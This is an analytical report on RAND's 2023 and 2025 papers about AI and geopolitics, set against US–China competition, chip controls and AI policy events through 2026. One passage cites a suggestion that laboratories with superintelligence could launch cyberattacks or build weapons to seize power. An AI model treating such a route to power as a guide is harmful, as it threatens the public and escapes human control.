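# RAND's "AI and Geopolitics: How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?" (2023) and its 2025 sequel

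## RAND, scenario planning and the AI debate of late 2023

In November 2023 the American research organization RAND published *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a short paper on how artificial intelligence might change the balance of power among countries, and between governments and technology companies. It sketched four ways control over AI development could turn out and drew advice for governments from them. In July 2025 RAND published a longer report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which set out eight futures for a world with far more capable machines. Barry Pavel, Ivana Ke, Lea Sabbag and Gregory Smith worked on both, joined by three newcomers for the 2025 report. Michael Spirtas, James Ryseff, Keller Scholl and Domenique Lumpkin co-wrote only the 2023 paper.

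Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, even inside RAND. The 2025 report uses the term for AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, use a less demanding definition, which covers systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A system could meet the second definition years before the first, so two people can agree about the technology and still give different dates for AGI. The 2023 paper mentions AGI once, without defining it, as something governments should prepare for by practicing on the AI they already have.

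### RAND and the gap it saw

RAND is a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, California. The US Army Air Forces created it in 1946 as Project RAND, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the civilian mathematicians and engineers who had helped win the war. It split from Douglas two years later. According to RAND's *Our History*, its researchers developed theories of nuclear deterrence, turned wargaming into an analytic tool and did some of the earliest work on AI; six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, began as RAND reports. Governments and foundations pay for its research, and it runs four federally funded centers that advise US agencies on national and homeland security.

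By late 2023 the public debate about AI was mostly about lost jobs, growing inequality and the possibility of human extinction. Pavel and colleagues thought these concerns deserved attention, but they saw much less discussion of geopolitics and of which actors would lead the technology's development. That gap was real, though Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already published *National Power After AI*. *National Power After AI* argued that strategists were wrong to treat AI as a way to make aircraft or businesses 10 percent better, and that major innovations change which assets make a country powerful, as industrialization did. RAND's 2023 paper extended this earlier focus on states to include companies as contenders for control, along with the more speculative idea that AI systems could become geopolitical actors themselves.

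### The policy setting

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The US government had meanwhile started to treat AI as a question of strategic supply. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. These controls target compute, the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models.

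President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2 for the first global AI safety summit. RAND's paper, published on November 3, mentions neither event.

RAND contributed to the executive order, though people dispute how much. A letter from the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cites a Politico story that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety testing. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan and treats the order as a scheme to control speech, but its footnotes on RAND's connections are useful. They cite Anthropic's September 2023 announcement that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was one of five members of the trust that oversees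 the company. They also list Tasha McCauley, an adjunct RAND scientist who sat on OpenAI's board until that November. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, for Matheny to spend at his discretion, under the funder's program on risks from advanced AI. Nothing in the paper's web text ties that money to the paper, but RAND was advising governments about an industry to which it had high-level personal ties.

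### The evidence behind the 2023 paper

Pavel and colleagues drafted their scenarios, then showed them to technologists, policymakers and scholars from many sectors as a baseline for criticism. They drew their findings and recommendations from those conversations. The web text omits the experts' names, their number and how they were chosen, and it gives no probability for any scenario. Its four notes cite a think-tank study of US–Chinese competition in defense innovation, an article on catastrophic risk by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a RAND experiment on AI and biological attacks, and a *Wired* story about the views of OpenAI's chief executive.

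This limits what the paper can support. When the authors report a "consensus" among their experts, as they do about China, readers cannot tell how many people agreed or whether anyone objected. The order of work may also matter, since people who receive four finished futures are likely to correct the details and perhaps less likely to propose a fifth. Informed opinion is a fair description of the paper, which RAND published in Expert Insights, a series it says offers perspectives on timely policy issues.

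### Scenarios and forecasts

The four futures in the 2023 paper are scenarios, which describe what could happen so that planners can test their plans against it. Some of the conclusions around them are forecasts, such as the view that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance. Forecasts state what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. These have no numbers, but it is fair to judge them more strictly than the scenarios, by whether events prove them wrong.

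Planners use scenarios partly because AI forecasts have been so unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When the same survey asked about full automation of labor, the median answer was 2116, so a change of target and wording moved the date by 69 years.

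The other reason is that some unlikely events would have consequences too serious to ignore. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001, for which defense planners work out responses without first agreeing on the odds. RAND applied the same reasoning to its own research a month after the 2023 paper, when it launched an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept AGI as a technically credible possibility because assuming otherwise would leave the United States with no ideas ready if it arrived. RAND now studies the subject at its permanent *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

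Someone can always describe a worse catastrophe, and Sarma and colleagues concede that this reasoning, pushed far enough, justifies almost any amount of precaution. Governments also cannot spend the same money on both a speculative emergency and present problems. Sarma and colleagues therefore favor measures that would help in many possible futures, such as technical expertise inside government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

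A vivid scenario feels more likely than a vague one, although every added step makes it less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33 percent. Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that spelling out the steps at least makes critics say which one is implausible. Both points appear in the RAND review, and both seem right. Each step seems worth debating separately, but the whole scenario deserves less belief than any one step.

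### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning, a method for connecting scenarios to decisions, around 1990 for a US Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating current trends into one most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argue in *Assumption-Based Planning* that this was reasonable in the fairly stable world of the Cold War, but not after the Soviet Union collapsed, when no single future was very likely. Their method starts from the assumptions behind the existing plan, which planners can know.

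The method has five steps. Planners list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes, and then identify which of them could fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, events or thresholds that show it weakening. They then choose shaping actions to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails anyway. In a later book with the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that matter most "load-bearing" and illustrates the last two steps with a car that has been acting up before an important dinner. Taking the car to the repair shop is a shaping action, while asking to borrow a neighbor's is a hedging action.

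The company-led scenario in the 2023 paper contains a plan that suits this method, though the paper does not apply the method itself. Under the plan, the United States relies on private firms to keep it ahead in AI, and the government buys what they invent. This depends on the assumptions that American firms will keep building better models than Chinese firms, and that the government can obtain and use the American firms' best systems. The plan fails if either assumption is false, and either could become false within a few years.

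A useful signpost for the American lead would be a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, that equals the best American model on an outside evaluator's tests. A signpost for government access would be federal agencies still working with models more than a year older than those the same companies sell to businesses. Washington could shape the first assumption by funding academic research and computing, and hedge against its failure by strengthening cyber defenses now against an adversary with equally good AI. Better pay for technical staff would help with the second assumption, since Pavel and colleagues give uncompetitive salaries as one reason the government lags behind private developers.

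Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and AI test scores are often neither. Sarma and colleagues recount that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. The first signpost above therefore specifies an outside evaluator and a model that anyone can download, so that other people can repeat the test on the same model.

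The example has a close precedent. In 1987 RAND's analysts noticed that a proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Dewar calls the assumption reasonable at the time but not certain to hold. After the analysts pointed it out, the Army changed the doctrine to address the importance of keeping the lead, and the lead held. Late in 2000, the analysts told a manufacturing company that its plans depended on a continued economic boom, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Both cases are anecdotes from the method's developers. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove a planning method works, and they propose a softer test, whether planners find it useful.

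Dewar also complains that outside experts often write well-researched scenarios that turn out to be hard to relate to an organization's decisions. Assumption-based planning avoids this by building each scenario from the failure of an assumption in an actual plan. The 2023 scenarios start instead from the question of who controls AI and are not based on any particular agency's plan, so a government that wants to use them has to supply the plan and look for its assumptions itself.

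### RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues favor such exercises, with reservations. They recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios and stop treating them as dates to plan around. They rate the robustness of trends in compute, investment, and the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates as high, but that of any specific date as low. They also want planners to set explicit triggers for rethinking, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. Yet they warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, since AI had already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. These recommendations are compatible only if a trigger requires planners to reconsider the plan but leaves open what they do next.

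The review's main reservation about forecasting is that nobody can yet check how reliable it is. AGI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. Developers can game the tests that measure progress, and AI models soon score near the top of them anyway. Independent researchers also have not systematically tested the forecasting models that shape expectations.

Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts can shape what they predict, a point they think people often overlook. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed it up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or encourage complacency. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, became a target that chipmakers coordinated around, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. This effect was useful for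 the chip industry, but it looks less benign between rival states, where a widely read scenario of one state's breakthrough could help persuade another to start the race it fears.

Forecasters and AI laboratories also share social networks and incentives, so many of them can be wrong in the same direction at once. The review is an example of these close ties. Its authors thank Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the forecasting models they assess, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress they also discuss. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of fast economic change. They name RAND among the organizations whose evaluation work deserves more public and philanthropic funding.

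The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the review's prose, working from a researcher's outlines, and the human authors directed, checked and revised the drafts. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that did not exist. Sarma and colleagues verified every reference and saw no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction, though they acknowledge that the models may share blind spots. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make the three models, are among the companies with the most to gain or lose from what people believe about AGI, so readers have some reason to check the review's summaries of the debate against the original works.

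## The 2023 paper's four scenarios of who controls AI

Pavel and colleagues describe four ways AI development could unfold in the near term, "depending on who is in control". They give each scenario one paragraph and do not rank the scenarios or discuss whether one could turn into another. They state some of the assumptions each scenario depends on and leave others unstated.

### U.S. Companies Lead the Way

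In this scenario, American technology companies control AI without any dramatic change having to occur. The US government continues to let them develop AI without regulation that changes their behavior. The companies direct almost all spending on research and development, most American technical talent goes to Silicon Valley, and government staff lag behind in understanding and using the technology. The government waits for companies to invent what it wants, then buys it. Pavel and colleagues expect this future to look much like 2023, with aggressive collection of consumer data and plenty of disinformation on social media.

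*AI and Geopolitics* links the hands-off policy to a long-standing American belief that free markets and the profit motive advance technology fastest. The scenario depends on political calm, as well as on the American lead and the government access discussed above. The government might abandon the policy if an AI-assisted attack killed many people, or even if officials only expected one.

The four scenarios are about power between companies and governments, and other countries barely appear. "AI and Geopolitics" returns to this subject in its findings, where it argues that big technology companies reach further into people's lives than older multinationals did, because they gather data on locations and habits and influence how information spreads. It says this has contributed to polarization in several countries and regime change in others, but it names no country and cites no evidence.

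### U.S. Government Takeover

In this scenario, the US government takes control of AI. As AI advances quickly and fear of a catastrophe grows, the government abandons its usual light regulation of software. It uses nationalization and comprehensive regulation to gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centers, advanced algorithms and talent, perhaps shared with like-minded allies such as the United Kingdom. AI then becomes a state project like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Program.

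A government monopoly on AI only works if the government can keep control of all the inputs. Data centers are large and hard to move, but algorithms leak, and researchers can resign or move abroad. Pavel and colleagues find that AI lacks the chokepoints that help governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which makes a lasting monopoly seem unlikely. The scenario also requires a government that can run the program, while the company-led scenario describes officials who cannot keep up with the engineers. The historical comparisons do not settle whether a government could do this, because in both earlier projects the government started its own effort and did not have to take a profitable consumer business from its owners.

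The scenario also groups nationalization with comprehensive regulation, which is quite a different policy. A nationalized laboratory builds what the government orders, while a regulated one still belongs to its shareholders and chooses its projects within the rules.

Pavel and colleagues say more about national power in this scenario than in any other. Other governments start AI programs for fear of being left behind, which could lead to an arms race. Countries that cannot develop AI or bring it into their workforces suffer economically. A takeover meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore create a new danger, though the authors do not weigh the two dangers against each other.

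### Chinese Surprise

In one scenario, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the search company Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, announce a major breakthrough. "AI and Geopolitics" compares the shock to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Policymakers in the advanced democracies have overlooked and played down Chinese progress for some time. Meanwhile, Chinese companies and laboratories have received large amounts of government funding and used data from a huge population. Under a policy of military-civil fusion, industry, universities and government also share the same AI infrastructure. Together, these advantages allow China to expand its research faster than anyone has before.

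Shared infrastructure would plausibly help China. Its large population is a less obvious advantage, because records of what people buy or watch are good for recommending products but may add little to a general-purpose model. The scenario also gives China enormous computing power without explaining how it gets around American export controls on chips. The surprise depends on other countries paying little attention to Chinese research. If American officials had followed it closely, China might still take the lead, but the United States would have had time to respond.

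The story ends with American political and military leaders worrying that China will gain an asymmetric military advantage. It does not cover whether China gains one or how China uses it. The experts RAND consulted thought such a breakthrough highly unlikely, so the scenario served more as a test of complacency than as a forecast.

### Great Power Public-Private Consortium

In the last scenario, AI is controlled by a partnership of governments, global industry, civil society, universities and research institutes, funded by many governments. Members share data and computing resources, and jointly develop methods to check whether AI systems are reliable and trustworthy. International bodies set standards for responsible use. The result is a "healthy AI sector" that supports growth while members work to make the systems fair, safe and secure.

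Pavel and colleagues don't explain why the consortium would form, although they trace the takeover scenario to fear and the Chinese scenario to neglect. Rival states would have to share technology with military uses, and companies would have to pool resources with competitors. Members would also need a way to detect when one of them was secretly building something better on its own. The scenario's title refers to great powers, but the paragraph names none, so it is unclear whether China is a member. The accompanying photograph shows leaders at the 2023 summit of the Group of Seven, to which China does not belong. If China stays outside, the consortium is an alliance against a competitor and might provoke the same arms race as a takeover.

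Nobody loses in this scenario. "AI and Geopolitics" mentions economic growth but not how countries would divide it, and its paragraph on the scenario reads more like a goal than a forecast.

### Two variables behind the scenarios

The 2023 paper sorts its scenarios by who controls AI. It has no explicit scale of centralization, which RAND added only in the 2025 report. The scenarios also seem to differ in whether control is public or private and in whether there is one leading actor or several. The placements below are an interpretation, since Pavel and colleagues do not use these categories.

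| Scenario | Public or private control | One leading actor or several |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Companies Lead the Way | Private | Several firms, all in one country |
| U.S. Government Takeover | Public | One government and its chosen partners |
| Chinese Surprise | Mostly public | One country, through three organizations |
| Great Power Public-Private Consortium | Mixed | Many members working together |

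The Chinese case is the hardest to place, because two of the three organizations are companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal accepts that Chinese firms and the state sometimes want different things but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, which supports calling the control mostly public. The company-led scenario is also awkward, because its leading firms all belong to one country and the number of leaders therefore depends on whether one counts firms or countries.

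The four scenarios leave out two possibilities. In one, several governments each run their own AI program, which the paper mentions only as a possible consequence of the American takeover. In the other, a single company pulls far ahead of everyone, including its own government. The second omission is strange because the paper treats companies as contenders for power. Segal does consider this case, and suggests that laboratories with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in all fields, could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power.

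### The missing diffuse scenario

All four scenarios have an identifiable controller, so a government that wanted to influence AI would know whom to contact, though it might get no response. None of the scenarios shows the future that the paper's findings describe. Pavel and colleagues expect the ability to build powerful AI applications to become "increasingly diffuse" as computing power grows, models become more efficient and open-source tools mature. They expect well-meaning researchers to do wonderful things with that ability and others to do terrible things.

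The scenarios and the finding could both hold if a few companies build the most capable models and millions of people adapt them. The scenarios would then describe control of the models, and the finding would describe their use. This only partly reconciles them, because the authors also tell governments that nobody can reliably predict where the next revolutionary advance will come from, and they report a belief among experts that it could come from smaller models with new designs. If so, development might spread as well as use.

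The gap matters because much of the paper's advice is for a world where AI is widely diffused. The authors ask governments to prepare for "very widespread proliferation" of advanced AI, including to wealthy individuals. A scenario for this would have to describe universities, small firms and criminal groups copying and changing a capable model. It would probably also include a failed government takeover, because officials could seize the largest data centers but the technology would already be elsewhere. The 2025 report includes roughly this kind of future.

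### Who rises and who falls

The scenarios only partly address the title's question of how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations. In the takeover scenario, the losers are the countries that cannot keep up, and the Chinese scenario involves a possible shift in military power between two countries. The company-led and consortium scenarios contain almost nothing about which nations gain or lose. No scenario covers what a country such as India or France could do to end up better off.

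Segal's analysis suggests that the paper could have considered the resources needed to stay at the frontier of AI. Middle powers, among them the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, hope to become strong in one part of the supply chain, such as energy or chips, and hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Both hopes are less realistic if the best models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing and money, and even less so if AI can speed up its own development, because the leading countries would then pull further ahead. Whether a nation rises or falls may thus depend less on who controls AI than on the resources needed to stay at the frontier, a factor that none of the four scenarios varies.

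The scenarios were short prompts for expert criticism, so they did not have to be complete. The finding about diffusion may even show that the exercise worked, if the experts objected that control would not stay with so few actors. But RAND also published the four scenarios for a general policy audience without adding a fifth, and readers who saw only the headings would think that somebody will control AI.

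### Private firms in December 2026

Three years later, the company-led scenario is the closest of the four to reality. According to Segal, the US government invested about $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different periods and exclude military spending, but the gap is too large for better accounting to change that conclusion.

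Federal policy has mostly followed the scenario too. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation.

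Two developments fit the 2023 scenarios less well. Pavel and colleagues imagined a government that buys what companies invent, which assumes the companies will sell on terms the government accepts. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even as it relied on Anthropic's Claude model to support American military operations in Iran.

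Surprisingly, the companies want rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of several leading laboratories called for limits within hours of each other on November 30, 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that similar appeals in September had produced no new laws or real enforcement. Some US states have AI laws, but the federal government still leaves regulation of the most advanced training largely to the firms.

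### Proposals for government control

The fear that sets off the takeover scenario now exists. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. No takeover has followed, which suggests that the scenario leaves out a step in which alarmed people in the industry have to persuade a president and Congress. This president has resisted.

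Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed proposal of any laboratory head. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlines five principles for a law. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would have to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to VandeHei and Allen, before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

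The testing principle comes closest to a takeover. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block internal training as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public were unacceptable. This veto would be a considerable power, but the companies would keep their data centers and staff and would still decide what to build.

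Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The first part of that definition would probably cover AGI as the 2025 report defines it. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules. The agency could supervise the destruction of forbidden systems, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would give the government more power than Amodei suggests, but for the opposite purpose from the one in RAND's scenario, where Washington takes over AI to build it.

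Neither proposal is law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any law would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

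David Sacks, a Trump adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and smaller developers cannot. He also says it would not work for the many small custom models spreading through businesses. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, since it would be among the companies best able to comply. A rule could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Both sides are arguing about a world in which AI is widely spread, which RAND's scenarios left out.

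### International cooperation

The consortium scenario is the furthest from reality. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which joins governments and companies as the scenario required. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

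British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking a broader arrangement, a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea, but Trump rejects global AI rules, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *'Rise to this moment'*. The same article describes a new AI defense partnership between Britain and the United States, which looks closer to the takeover scenario, with its select allies, than to a consortium.

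After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a hotline for reporting incidents, a step Amodei applauds. Days later, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, after meeting President Xi again, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, though Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that he gave no details.

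A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis. RAND's consortium would require much more cooperation, since its members would fund joint projects and share computing resources. Amodei favors coordinating with China on safety, but he also wants to block its purchases of chips and its remote access to foreign data centers.

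## The 2023 paper's judgements on China, regulation and resilience, compared with events

### China and new breakthroughs

The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, because the United States is better at empowering private companies to innovate. Pavel and colleagues add that China was unlikely to catch up with or surpass the United States in producing breakthroughs. Whether these judgements were right depends on what counts as a breakthrough. A company that matches another's result four months later for less money has caught up quickly, but the company that got there first made the breakthrough.

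This distinction became important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had introduced that approach to the public in September 2024. DeepSeek published the model's weights and much of its method, and its researchers showed that a model could learn to reason from rewards for correct answers alone, without first studying worked examples. This contributed to open science, but OpenAI already had a reasoning model, so with R1 DeepSeek was mostly catching up quickly. Investors were alarmed anyway, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, says DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

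The US government now measures the gap. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, with a method that psychologists use to compare exam candidates. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the model's odds of solving the task. CAISI (2026) reports ability scores of 800 for V4 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triple the odds, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one mathematics contest, V4 solved 97 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. But on a private software test, whose tasks DeepSeek could not have seen, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

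Three months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared to close most of the gap. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites an overall ranking in which K3 trailed only those two models. It also cites a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up.

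British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control over what the program executed, while the best American models did so for about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. In late November, Gul still described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

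Much of the progress in Chinese models may also come from American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms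 and data also mattered.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of distillation's share. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a panelist points out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could pick up the habit from text on the open web. If the US official is right, the experts have a good defense, because a company that learns from another's answers can follow closely but cannot get ahead that way. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

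For language models, the prediction that China would not produce a major new advance has roughly held. Video is less clear, since Gul ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the most capable video generators. The prediction about catching up looks worse, at least if judged by what Chinese models can do rather than by who invented the technique. The experts' reasoning has held up least well, because they credited America's private sector, and China's progress has also come largely from private companies. Gul counts dozens of capable Chinese developers, including a phone maker, a food-delivery company and DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund.

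The experts' confidence is also at odds with the paper's own Chinese Surprise scenario, in which democratic policymakers play down Chinese progress until it shocks them. Some officials later did play down that progress. After CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates". That November, after testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI itself noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the front of the field.

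### China and the use of AI

Pavel and colleagues thought China could still lead in putting AI to use, because it has a record of refining technology that others invented and the Communist Party favors applications across society. China might do better at building existing AI into its "workflows, weapons, and systems", while the United States fell behind in making the parts work together.

Developers in many countries like cheap Chinese models. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A Chinese analysis, Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), cites a figure of about 41 percent for Chinese open models' share of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It adds that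 ChatGPT is still far ahead among consumers worldwide. The popularity of Chinese models with developers does not show that Chinese factories or ministries use AI better than American ones, because an American company that runs a Chinese model raises China's share of the market, but the gain in productivity is American.

Evidence about use inside China is thinner and points both ways. Government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing. That policy fits the prediction, but the documents don't show its results. Huxiu finds Chinese models noticeably less stable on long tasks that require many tools, and integration depends on that kind of reliability. Huxiu expects them to need another one to two years to catch up in complex programming and two to four to win stable use by businesses worldwide. The United States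 hardly looks behind in weapons, since its military has already used Claude in operations in Iran. The prediction remains plausible, but it is difficult to prove wrong because Pavel and colleagues wrote only that China "could" lead.

Later work at RAND gives this half of the judgement more weight than the other. In *A New Age of Nations* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that success in the AI era is a social challenge and not strictly a technological one. RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026) quotes him as saying that leading countries "will not merely have the best AI models" but will make their societies more competitive. He recommends that the United States build AI expertise in the public sector, teach AI skills widely, improve the information environment, reform institutions to cut bureaucracy, and support applications that widen opportunity. In an earlier paper with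 Agachi, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), he had already argued that the gains come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the military, and warned that this may take longer than enthusiasts claim.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reaches a similar conclusion about more advanced systems. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might not always succeed. But if AI speeds up its own development, a growing lead in models could outweigh differences in schools and bureaucracy. His thesis is also hard to test, because people can always describe the winner's society as the more competitive one afterward. Still, it fits the history of earlier technologies, and most of the steps he proposes would be worth taking even if he is wrong about AI.

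### Are chips a chokepoint?

Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacks obvious inputs to regulate, since data and computing power are widely available to companies large and small. By contrast, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely on controlling the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, which few countries can make and inspectors can measure. The claim about AI was true for a company that wanted to rent a few chips and adapt an existing model, but it was already doubtful for training the most capable models, which requires thousands of advanced chips working together.

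Advanced chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China has struggled to replace this supply. Nvidia held 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and China's own chips have high defect rates and are scattered among many developers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States.

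The 2023 paper is inconsistent about how widely available AI computing resources are. In its takeover scenario, Washington and its allies gain a monopoly over them, which would be impossible if they were as widely available as the findings suggest. By 2025 Pavel and colleagues were treating export controls as a tool governments could use.

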